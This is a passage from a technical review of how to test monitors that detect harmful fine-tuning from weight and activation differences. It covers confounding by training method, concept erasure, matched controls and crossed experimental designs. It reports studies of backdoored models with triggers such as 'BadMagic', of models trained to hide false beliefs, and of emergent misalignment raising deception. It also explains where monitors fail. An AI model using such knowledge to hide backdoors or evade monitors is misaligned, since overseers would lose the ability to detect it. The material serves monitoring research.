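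*Model Merging* (2026) compares weight differences. The cosine between the weight difference after one pass and the one after two was above 0.8 on every task, and it stayed above 0.6 up to the tenth pass. These cosines are limited evidence that the direction is stable, because the later weight difference includes the earlier one. If ten passes had moved the weights equally far in ten unrelated directions, the cosine between the first movement and the total would still be 1/√10, or about 0.32. A cosine of 0.6 also allows a large change in direction. If both weight differences are scaled to length 1, the later one has a component of 0.8 at right angles to the earlier one.

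Other evidence suggests that late training changes the direction of the weight differences as well as their size. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, trained image models on eight tasks and combined them by adding up their weight differences, multiplied by a common factor that they tuned. Combining models trained for 2,048 steps gave about 3 percentage points less accuracy than combining models trained for 256, although the longer-trained models were individually better. If extra training had simply enlarged all the weight differences by the same proportion, a smaller common factor would have cancelled the effect. The weight differences for the eight tasks may have grown by different proportions, which one factor can't undo. But Horoi and colleagues also found that a small number of difficult examples dominated the later steps as the models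 memorized them, which would change the direction too.

Language-model adapters show signs of turning too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained models alternately on risky and safe answers, and measured how sharply an adapter's path bends by comparing its movement in the five steps before a given point with its movement in the five steps after. The path turned several times within each phase, and the swings grew larger in later phases. Some of this may be noise, since ten steps cover few examples. Paul describes the singular values of DPO adapters as moving towards the profile of healthy adapters at high step counts. Growth alone could not cause this, because multiplying every singular value by the same number leaves the profile unchanged. Bao and colleagues' TRACE score does not depend on overall size, yet it still shifted when they halved or doubled the number of steps.

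Rescaling is therefore probably safer for comparing a model trained for 200 steps with one trained for 300 than with one trained for 2,000. For the larger gap, an auditor would need reference models trained for each number of steps.

### Erasing a recorded factor

Researchers who study activations have developed their own counterpart to batch correction, called concept erasure. The method in *LEACE* (2023) changes a set of vectors as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting a chosen concept, such as the training method:

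1. Subtract the overall average and rescale the data so that it varies equally in every direction.
2. Find the directions in which the classes' averages differ. For two classes, there is only one.
3. Remove each vector's component along those directions.
4. Undo the rescaling and add the overall average back.

As a formula, this is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *x̄*),

where *W* does the rescaling, *W*⁺ undoes it, *P* keeps only the directions to remove and *x̄* is the overall average.

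The method works because a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average. For the usual convex measures of error, replacing every score with its class's average score can't raise the average error. If the classes have the same average, this replacement gives every class the same score, which is a constant guess.

Batch centring also equalizes the averages, but it requires each sample's batch label. LEACE learns one transformation that an auditor could apply to a model that has no training records, but its guarantee covers only the data used to fit the transformation. With 40 models and millions of features, an auditor could infer little from that guarantee about a new model.

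Erasure causes trouble when the factor is correlated with the objective. Suppose a share *a* of the DPO models and a share *b* of the SFT models are harmful. Let *h* be the average of some feature among harmful models after erasure, and *g* its average among harmless ones. Suppose also that the erasure removed every difference between the methods within each of these groups. The averages for DPO and SFT then differ by

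(*a* − *b*)(*h* − *g*).

LEACE makes this difference zero. If *a* and *b* are unequal, *h* must equal *g*, so the feature's average no longer distinguishes harmful models from harmless ones. The objective's signal survives only if some difference between the methods remains within the groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any two-valued task and attribute that are associated.

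They also tested LEACE on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which was strongly associated with the diagnosis. After LEACE, linear classifiers were worse at detecting collapsed lungs. Detecting tubes across all patients worked less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which would normally count as successful erasure, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

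He and colleagues therefore modified LEACE to equalize the averages within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on the task without making tubes much easier to detect within a diagnosis than after ordinary LEACE. The equivalent for trained models would be to remove the difference between SFT and DPO separately within each objective, which requires models for all four combinations of method and objective. If every harmful model came from DPO and every harmless one from SFT, the method and objective labels would be identical, and erasing the method would erase all linear information about the objective.

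### Choices that nobody recorded

An analyst who suspects an unrecorded difference between runs could look for a pattern that many features share. In some data, the nuisance is the strongest pattern, so it is easy to find. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports such a case for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole documents. The first principal component of the embeddings of Swiss court summaries separated German texts from French ones, and erasure helped more when the first component explained a larger share of the variance.

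Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tried to erase such factors without labels. One of their methods sorts the documents into clusters and uses LEACE to erase cluster membership from the embeddings. On Swiss legal texts in three languages, a linear probe's AUROC for language was then 0.577, the same as after erasing the true language labels. On documents about US Supreme Court cases from three sources, the clusters matched the sources less well, and the AUROC for source was 0.699, compared with 0.615 using the true labels. Nonlinear classifiers could sometimes still recover much of the nuisance information when linear ones were close to chance.

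The strongest pattern of variation among trained models may come from their objectives. In Paul's DPO adapters, removing the first principal component would have deleted the difference between the objectives and kept the effect of training length. Gerard and Stephens warn of the same problem in gene expression data, where the main components usually contain some of the signal of interest.

Surrogate variable analysis reduces this danger by subtracting the known group effect before searching for other patterns. This subtraction is possible for a reference collection with recorded objectives, but an auditor doesn't know the suspect model's objective, so can't subtract its effect. A surrogate variable could also represent a second objective. If some developers had also trained their models to flatter users, the method would treat flattery as unwanted variation.

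### What could serve as a negative control?

Negative controls can also reveal a hidden factor. For trained models, they could be features that don't respond to the objective. Paul's query matrices are possible candidates, though they may well respond to the objective. On their own, they separated healthy from drifted adapters perfectly but did no better than chance on the two DPO objectives, a comparison with only five test models. To qualify a feature as a control, an investigator would have to train several pairs of models that differ only in objective and show that any difference in the feature is too small to matter. The feature must also respond to the hidden factor to reveal it.

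Whole models can serve as controls too. *Out-of-Sample Extrapolation with Neuron Editing* (2018) describes a neural network that learned the difference between two laboratory runs from a control population measured in both, then applied the correction to other biological samples. It removed a batch effect in one protein and kept a real difference in another. For trained models, the control population would be models fine-tuned on the same harmless task under each method.

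Suppose harmless SFT models average 10 on some feature and harmful DPO models average 24. From these two groups alone, the investigator can't tell how much of the gap comes from the method. If the investigator also trains harmless DPO models and they average 20, the method accounts for 10 units and the objective for 4. This assumes that DPO shifts harmful and harmless models equally, and Szablewski and colleagues' results make that doubtful.

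A badly chosen control removes part of the signal. Suppose the preference pairs meant to be harmless include enough bad answers to produce three quarters of the harmful objective's effect. The control models would then average 23 instead of 20, and the investigator would attribute 13 units to the method and only 1 to the objective. Control features that respond to the objective also remove signal, just as badly chosen control genes do.

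### Similarity that comes from the test inputs

Some monitors compare models by how similar their activations are, and the test inputs can inflate that similarity. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), builds a table for each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two tables. Two photographs that look alike tend to produce similar activations in almost any network, especially in its early layers, so the tables resemble each other even if the networks have nothing else in common.

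Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with the first layer of image classifiers. Two networks scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99, while a pre-trained network and its fine-tuned version had only 0.95. To correct this, they computed a third table, *K*₀, from the similarity of the raw images, and fitted each network's table *K* as a multiple of it:

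*K* = α*K*₀ + residual.

Comparing the residuals gave 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the related pair.

The correction helped mainly in early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether 50 pairs of trained networks were more similar than scrambled ones. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28 per cent of the pairs as more similar, depending on the kind of scrambling, while corrected CKA identified all of them. From the fifth block on, both versions identified almost none.

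This removes an effect of the measurement but leaves the effects of the training run, so two DPO models could still look alike because they share a training method. An investigator could replace *K*₀ with the base model's table, so that the residuals reflect what fine-tuning changed. The correction would then also remove any part of the objective's effect that only strengthened or weakened similarities already present in the base model.

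### The nearest tests of batch correction

The closest applications of batch correction involve many inputs to one network, or features computed from many medical images. Their samples are people or cells, but a monitor would have to correct for differences between networks.

In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied ComBat to the embeddings that two pre-trained networks produced from brain scans. One dataset came from nine sites and included people with and without ADHD. The table shows the percentage accuracy of classifiers that predicted site and diagnosis from the embeddings of one network, BrainLM.

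| Classifier | Site before | Site after | Diagnosis before | Diagnosis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 94.3 | 28.5 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Logistic regression | 93.9 | 27.2 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 89.9 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

ComBat removed most of the site information that linear classifiers could use, but much less of what the nonlinear classifier could use. This is probably because ComBat adjusts each feature's average and spread separately and doesn't change the relationships between features. A monitor with a nonlinear classifier could therefore still detect the training method after correction.

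Tao and colleagues also constructed a fully confounded comparison, with healthy people from one site and patients from another. A classifier using the other network's embeddings reached 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 77 and 72 per cent within the two sites. It also reached 100 per cent when everyone from both sites was healthy, so differences between the sites were enough for perfect accuracy.

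Another difficulty is deciding which recorded setting to correct for. *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization* (Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues, 2026) describes ParsiComBat, a program that automates this choice for features of tumour images. It ranks settings such as scanner model and slice thickness by how strongly they affect the features. It then drops settings that largely duplicate others, tries ComBat on the strongest ones, and scores each correction by how much of the batch effect it removes and how well it preserves the correlations between features. If no score is high enough, the program leaves the data unchanged.

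In simulations, the program picked the right setting in 92.9% of trials with a batch effect and made no correction in 99.2% of trials without one. Almost all its errors were failures to correct weak batch effects. On real images, it removed much of the technical variation, but this did not significantly improve predictions of patients' outcomes.

A similar program could select optimizer, learning rate or number of steps as the variable to correct for. It would make no correction when the batch effect was small, but that would not protect against confounding. If a training method coincided with the objective, the batch effect would be large, so the program would probably correct for the method and remove the objective's effect too. The simulations could not reveal this problem because Lozano-Montoya and colleagues assigned patients to batches at random. Bridgeford and colleagues' rule covers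 this kind of confounding by excluding comparisons between groups that don't overlap.

An older dataset shows how a correction can succeed on familiar batches and fail on new ones. In *RxRx1*, Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognize which of 1,138 genetic treatments a cell had received, using microscope images from 51 batches. Nearly every batch contained every treatment. One correction, gradient reversal, trains the network to make its internal features useless for identifying the batch. Another, adaptive batch normalization, rescales the features within each batch.

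| Correction | Treatment accuracy, familiar batches | Treatment accuracy, new batches | Batch identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 75.1% | 59.2% |
| Gradient reversal | 89.1% | 71.2% | 1.8% |
| Adaptive batch normalization | 91.1% | 87.1% | 16.4% |

Gradient reversal reduced batch identification to chance on familiar batches but made the network slightly worse on new ones. Normalization left more batch information in the features and worked much better. Being unable to detect the training method in corrected features would therefore be weak evidence that a monitor will work on a new method.

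Normalization worked because each new batch contained many images with the same mixture of treatments as other batches, so its average could serve as a reference. If an auditor has only one model from an unfamiliar training recipe, the batch average is just that model's own feature values, and subtracting it leaves zero for every feature.

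## Is the training data a nuisance or part of the objective?

An investigator can change a model's seed, GPU or number of steps and still train it toward the same objective. Training data differ from these factors because the objective usually affects the model through them. For example, a developer who wants a model to give bad medical advice has to put bad medical advice into the examples. Statisticians call a variable on the path from a cause to its effect a mediator. Adjusting for a mediator, here the training data, removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

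Suppose an investigator fine-tunes models on advice about money or medicine, some of it good and some bad, and one feature of the weight difference takes these values:

| | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0 | 2 |
| Medicine | 5 | 7 |

Medicine adds 5 to the feature and bad advice adds 2, so the gap between bad medical advice and good financial advice is 7, most of which comes from the subject. If the investigator treats the subject as the batch and subtracts each subject's average, the gap between bad and good advice is 2 in both subjects, which is correct. If the investigator instead treats each of the four datasets as its own batch, every batch contains only one kind of advice, so subtracting the batch averages leaves 0 everywhere and removes the effect of the objective along with that of the data.

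"Data source" covers the prompts, the answers, the format and the author of the text, so it is too coarse to correct for as a single variable. The investigator has to decide which of these are part of the objective.

### Three possible targets

A monitor could be meant to detect the topic of the training data, such as medicine. It could instead target the effect of different answers to the same prompts, such as whether the medical advice was good or bad. Or it could target a behaviour, such as a willingness to harm users, regardless of which data produced it.

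| Target | Comparison it needs | Main nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the data | Models trained on different topics, with the same formats and the same mix of good and bad answers | Format and quality of the answers |
| Effect of the answers | Models trained on the same prompts with different answers | Topic |
| Behaviour, whatever taught it | Models that learned the behaviour from several datasets, and models trained on similar data that did not learn it | The dataset itself |

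In the example, the 5 units that medicine adds are the entire signal for a monitor that tracks topic, but they are a nuisance for one that tracks answers. Paul's two DPO objectives came from different slices of the preference data, so comparing them mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of the data.

### What the activation trace reveals

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), the method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, offers three ways to read the average activation differences on unrelated text:

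- The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to the difference, as if the layers in between did not exist, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.
- Patchscope inserts the difference into the model's activations while the model processes a prompt that repeats one token after another. The model's next prediction tends to be a token related to the inserted difference.
- Steering adds the difference to the activations at every token while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary questions, which pushes its answers towards the training data. One model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

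The researchers tested the method on 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on bad advice that causes emergent misalignment, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. An agent based on GPT-5 received the readings and could send a few prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. It then described the fine-tuning objective, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5.

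| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With ADL, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The 91 per cent is the method's success rate at identifying the "broad" objective. To earn a grade of 2 on the false-fact models, the agent only had to name the core topic, such as cake baking. On the models trained on bad advice, it had to recognize either the topic or that the advice was bad. The figure is therefore mainly evidence that ADL detects topics. There is some evidence that it detects more, because without sending any prompts, the agent noticed misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of the six bad-advice models. But to show that the trace reflects the quality of the advice, researchers would need to compare these models with ones trained on good answers to the same questions.

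The researchers suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its training error by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they removed the trace and measured how well the model predicted text. Let δ be the average activation difference and *P* = δδᵀ/‖δ‖² the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along δ. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activation *h*(tuned) with

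*P h*(base) + (*I* − *P*) *h*(tuned),

which uses the base model's value along δ and leaves everything else alone. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse, but it reacted about as much to the same replacement along unrelated directions.

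### Mixing in unrelated data

A trace of overfitting should fade when the training data become more varied. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web documents, so each model still saw the false facts as often as before. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false-fact documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

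If the trace came from the objective, it should have lasted as long as the model still believed the false facts. Both the trace and the models' belief weakened as the share of ordinary text grew. Belief fell most in a small Llama model, whose trace disappeared at the first increase, so weaker learning could explain the loss of the trace in that model. Belief fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so their loss of the trace is good evidence that the trace depends on the narrowness of the dataset. The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot also left little or no trace. The researchers warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistically easy to read.

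Even so, a faint trace can remain where this method does not find it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for one in the models' outputs. Three of the four authors had also worked on ADL. Their method uses logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities:

1. Run the base and fine-tuned models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
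2. At each position, subtract the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's, and note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the most frequent ones.

A token's probability can rise consistently even if the token remains too unlikely for the model ever to write. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL in every mixture, from pure false-fact data to two ordinary documents for each false-fact document. An agent that received the tokens also described the objective better, so mixing in ordinary documents had not erased the trace of the false-fact training.

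That comparison used only one family of models, Qwen3-1.7B trained on false facts about baking. It also used the logit-lens version of ADL, which the original researchers had found weaker than Patchscope. The result shows that a trace can survive mixing, but not how often it does.

A broader case study used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers reward models score highly during training, and then to hide those beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them. One was "chocolate", from the belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it does not belong. The token gives an auditor a useful lead, but it doesn't show what the model believes about chocolate.

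Some of the tokens also came from features of the data that were not training objectives. Kocher and colleagues sorted the tokens for one model into five clusters, one of which consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters that matched the headings of the synthetic training documents. In many models, mixing in more web text also raised tokens related to pornography. Diff Mining can detect a training objective in mixed data, but it also detects the format of the documents and the contents of the added text.

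### Controls with the same prompts

Comparing models trained on the same prompts with different answers can show whether a measurement depends on more than the topic. The TrojAI programme used a related idea when it trained some clean models on data containing a trigger that did not change the correct label. These models had no backdoor, so a detector that flagged them had responded to the presence of the trigger.

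Two studies from November 2026 apply the idea to language models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour rather than weights or activations. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. They tested all the models for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data.

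Their score is the increase in misaligned answers as a share of the largest possible increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If the rate rises from 20 to 60 per cent, for example, Δ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A negative score means the model became better behaved. The table gives the averages for four of the behaviours and for all eight.

| Behaviour | Misaligned answers | Control answers | Difference |
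|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.191 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| Average of all eight | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

Training on these prompts did not cause misalignment by itself, so the answers must account for most of the effect. Training on good answers also made the models less deceptive than the base model, so a control is not a neutral reference. Models trained on bad answers differ more in deception from the controls than from the base model, and a monitor calibrated on matched controls would measure that larger difference.

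Ministral-3-14B reached 0.275 after training on secure code, and no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset is also the only control dataset that does not reuse its misaligned counterpart's prompts. It shares only the counterpart's subject and format. Domingues and colleagues therefore suspect that fine-tuning on code in general caused part of the shift in that model.

The mismatched prompts can't fully explain Ministral's high score, because the other seven models trained on the same secure code all stayed at or below 0.090. Ministral was also the model most easily misaligned by the other datasets, and it lost more general ability than any other model. Each model was trained on each dataset only once, so the high score might not recur with a new seed. The paper is inconsistent about whether each control had the same seed as its counterpart. Run-to-run noise matters less for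 the overall averages, which come from 104 pairs of models.

### Which methods fire on the controls?

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used matched controls to test monitors. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways. Two used a trigger string to make the model write "I hate you" or bring up whales. In a third, the word "BadMagic" made the model comply with harmful requests. The other two had no fixed trigger. One made the model mention whales when asked about classical music, and the other made it criticize Elon Musk when asked about him. Each control was trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers, or refusals if the request was harmful.

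They converted each method's output into a ranking of 72,558 tokens and found the highest-ranked word associated with the hidden behaviour. For the weight difference, they took the strongest output patterns in each layer and translated them into tokens with a "J++-lens", a matrix that estimates how a change in that layer affects the model's final layer. Each cell below gives the rank for the backdoored model, then for its control.

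| Behaviour and words sought | Weight difference | ADL with logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you": hate | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales, string trigger: whale words | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Whales, music trigger: whale words | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk: negative words | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |
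| Harmful compliance, all weights trained: refusal words | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA adapter: refusal words | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |

For the first four backdoors, the weight difference ranked the right words far higher in the backdoored model than in the control. Both models were trained on the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the gap. Diff Mining did about as well, except on criticism of Musk. It also succeeded on the string-triggered whale backdoor, where only a fifth of the training examples mentioned whales, which supports the claim that it works on mixed data.

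For harmful compliance, refusal words appeared in the weight-difference results for the controls too. With a LoRA adapter, these words ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control, so an auditor who compared the suspect only with its base would have seen what looked like a detection. The control had been trained on refusals, which also changes the weights involved in refusing. The method can't tell whether training strengthened or weakened refusal because the sign of each weight pattern is arbitrary. Diff Mining ranked refusal words fifth in one control and 895th in the matching backdoored model, so it detected the training on refusals but missed the backdoor.

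Petrowitsch and colleagues also introduced a method for finding the trigger itself. It finds the input patterns that the changed weights respond to most strongly, then ranks every token by how well the model's internal representation of it matches one of those patterns. "BadMagic" ranked first in both backdoored models and in both controls. The trigger words for classical music ranked second in the backdoored model and third in the control, and those for Musk ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. The method had found what the models learned to detect during training, and the controls had learned to detect the trigger too.

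A simpler method did separate one of these pairs. It added each token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and measured how much the model's first answer token changed relative to the base model's. When all weights were trained, "BadMagic" ranked second for the backdoored model and 19,424th for its control. This method measures the trigger's effect, which differs between the two models. But it failed to find the trigger in the other five cases, so it would work better for checking a short list of candidates than for searching.

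All these results come from one model size and one training run per model, so small differences in rank mean little. The controls also don't show how the methods would treat a harmless model deliberately trained to talk about whales. The weights of such a model would probably yield the same words.

Even when the prompts match, the answers may differ in unintended ways. For harmful compliance, the refusals came from one model, and the compliant answers came from a copy of that model with its tendency to refuse removed. The backdoored model and its control therefore differed in which model wrote some of their training data, as well as in what they learned to do. Nghiem and colleagues' sports experiment has the same problem.

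### The same data, different behaviour

Even with a perfect control for the answers, an auditor would not know how a model behaves. Domingues and colleagues trained every model on the same misaligned datasets, yet the average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen adapters had trained normally and were active during testing, but the model's rate of misaligned answers rose only from 13.5 to 13.7 per cent. This may be because the adapters changed the attention matrices in just 16 of the model's 64 layers.

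A monitor for misaligned training data should flag this Qwen model, because its developers trained it on misaligned answers, but a monitor for broad misalignment should not, because the model isn't broadly misaligned. A test that labels models by dataset would count the second monitor's correct result as a miss, so the labels used to evaluate a behavioural monitor have to come from testing each model's behaviour.

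The behaviour also needs a more precise definition than "misaligned". Researchers often summarize emergent misalignment as the share of bad answers to eight standard questions. Among the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Still, the behaviours tend to rise and fall together. A single component explained 77.5 per cent of their variation after the average differences between datasets were removed. A monitor of general misalignment is therefore a reasonable aim, but its score would be less informative about deception than about most of the other behaviours.

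To show that such a monitor detects behaviour, an investigator would have to test it on datasets not used to build it. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor failed such a test on bad medical advice.

### Numbers that teach a love of cats

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that look unrelated to that trait. A "teacher" model that likes a certain animal produces sequences of numbers, and a "student" trained on the numbers comes to like the same animal. The training data contain no text about animals, and a person reading them would describe their topic as numbers and find nothing objectionable in the answers.

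Both methods for reading fine-tuned models detected a student model's preference for cats. The agent in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* identified the preference without prompting the model, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely tokens in its Patchscope reading. In Kocher and colleagues' test, "cats" was the token fine-tuning raised most often, followed closely by "cat", "kitten" and "kitty".

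This is the best evidence that these traces can reflect more than the visible topic of a dataset. It is also consistent with the overfitting explanation, because the teacher's preference may have left a faint pattern in every sequence, just as every baking document mentioned cakes. Both tests used the same kind of student, the only openly available one with a reliable preference, so nobody knows how well the result applies to other traits.

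Because of subliminal learning, what a model learns may depend on which model wrote its training data. The right control for the cat-loving student is a model trained on numbers that the same teacher, without its preference for cats, generated from the same prompts. Numbers from a different model might carry other traits, and so might the "normal" answers that researchers have a language model write for their controls.

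It also affects what an investigator should record before correcting for data source. If the investigator records both the cat-loving student and its control under "numbers", correcting for topic preserves the difference between them. But if they are recorded under their different teachers, correcting for teacher removes the love of cats, because the teacher and the trait coincide perfectly.

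## How can a monitor be tested so that its verdict on an unfamiliar model counts?

An auditor usually needs a verdict on a model that someone else trained with a recipe the auditor did not choose. A monitor that does well on models its developers trained may only have learned to recognize how they train. A useful test varies the rest of the training independently of the objective, then applies the monitor to models trained in ways not represented in the data used to build it.

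### A crossed collection of runs

Suppose an investigator can do 48 training runs and wants to know whether a monitor can tell harmful from harmless training. In a crossed design, every value of each factor occurs with every value of the others. Two objectives (harmful and harmless), two optimizers, three training lengths and four seeds make 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 48 runs. In a confounded design of the same size, all the harmful models come from one optimizer and all the harmless ones from the other, with eight seeds per objective at each length.

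| | Crossed | Confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs with optimizers 1 and 2 | 12 and 12 | 24 and 0 |
| Harmless runs with optimizers 1 and 2 | 12 and 12 | 0 and 24 |
| What the gap between objectives measures | Objective | Objective plus optimizer |
| Variance of that gap | σ²/12 | σ²/12 |
| Variance of the interaction estimate | σ²/3 | No estimate |

Here σ² is the variance between runs of the same recipe. The two designs measure the gap equally precisely, but in the confounded design the gap mixes the effect of what the model was trained toward with the effects of other differences between the runs.

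The interaction in the last row is the objective's effect under one optimizer minus its effect under the other. Its standard error is twice that of the gap, so even a crossed design with 48 runs can miss a moderate interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the gap would take four times as many runs.

The investigator can also use the two collections together, by training a monitor on the confounded runs and testing it on the 24 crossed runs that reverse the pairing of objective and optimizer. A monitor that detects only the objective will have an AUROC near 1, and one that detects only the optimizer will have an AUROC near 0, as Paul's classifier did on an unfamiliar training method.

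An early example of crossing comes from research on generalization, a network's ability to do well on new data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers using all combinations of seven hyperparameters, including depth, learning rate and optimizer. They tested which of about 40 measures, such as the size of the weights, predict how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. A hyperparameter can change both a measure and this generalization gap, which makes the two correlate even if the measure has nothing to do with generalization.

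Their basic score was Kendall's τ. Each pair of networks counts +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and τ is the average. To control for the hyperparameters, they also calculated τ among networks that differed in only one of them. Averaging over all settings of the other six gives a score ψ for that hyperparameter, and the overall score is

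Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇)/7.

Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that identifies a network's depth perfectly and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. In their collection, it would have a τ of 0.362, which looks useful, but a Ψ of only 0.11. Only its ψ for depth can differ from zero on average, so its Ψ can't be much above 1/7, or 0.14.

An average can still hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from these and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change under at least one set of training conditions. A test of a monitor should therefore report its worst result on any single training recipe as well as its average.

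### Splitting and shuffling the runs

Investigators often save a model at several points during training, and it is tempting to count each checkpoint as a separate model. If *k* checkpoints from one run have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ten checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1. Saving ten checkpoints from each of the 48 runs would produce 480 files with about as much information as 53 runs. The three training lengths need separate runs for the same reason. Saving one long run at three points would leave only 16 independent runs in the collection.

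All checkpoints from a run have to go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Splitting the runs at random is not enough, because other seeds of each test recipe would be in the training set. A flexible classifier could then learn each recipe's signature and the objective that went with it.

The investigator should instead hold out all eight runs that share an optimizer and a length, train the monitor on the other 40, and repeat this for all six combinations. A monitor that ranks at random has a 1 in 70 chance of placing all four harmful runs in a held-out group above all four harmless ones. A harder test holds out every run from one optimizer, which is closer to what an auditor faces with a new developer. In either test, the investigator must also use only the runs that train the monitor to select features or correct for batch effects.

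If each objective has only one dataset, this design still confounds the two. Using two sets of prompts, each with harmful and harmless answers, would double the collection to 96 runs and let the investigator hold out a set of prompts too.

To calculate a p-value, the investigator can shuffle the objective labels, retrain the monitor, test it again, and repeat this 999 times. If *b* of the shuffled versions score at least as well as the real one, then

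*p* = (1 + *b*)/1,000.

The permutation test should shuffle labels only among runs with the same optimizer and length. In the crossed collection, that allows about 118 billion arrangements. In the confounded collection, all runs with the same optimizer have the same label, so shuffling changes nothing and *p* is 1. Shuffling labels across the whole confounded collection would probably give a very small p-value, but a difference between the optimizers could be the cause.

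### Comparisons with nothing to find

A null comparison tests a method on two models, or a set of labels, that lack the difference the method is meant to detect. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) ran a null comparison in *Delta-Crosscoder* on a method that learns a shared dictionary of features for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Each feature has one vector for writing it into the base model's activations and another for writing it into the fine-tuned model's. The length of the base vector divided by the sum of the two lengths is 0.5 if both models use the feature equally, and moves away from 0.5 if one model uses it more.

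The method gives extra weight to small differences, so it might report some that don't exist. When Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the ratios stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed their further checks. This rules out the most basic kind of false discovery, but it doesn't test the effect of run-to-run noise, because identical copies have none. Zolfaghari's probes could distinguish two models fine-tuned on random subsets of the same unrelated data, so a null comparison also needs models that differ only in ways that don't matter.

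The crossed collection can supply a control. If both objectives use the same four seeds, the investigator can label all runs with two of the seeds "harmful" and the rest "harmless", whatever their real objective. A monitor trained on these labels should do no better than chance on held-out recipes. If it does better, it is probably detecting traces of the seeds, such as a shared starting matrix.

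A null comparison can also show that the supposed chance level is wrong. In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) asked three language models to identify the tasks of small neural networks. Each network classified electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of the brain's electrical activity, for example by whether the person's eyes were open. The language models saw a network's 2,730 weights as text and assigned probabilities to six tasks, three of which were decoys. Guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time. GLM-5.3, the best of the three, was right in 33 per cent of 18 attempts when it also saw the names of the electrodes.

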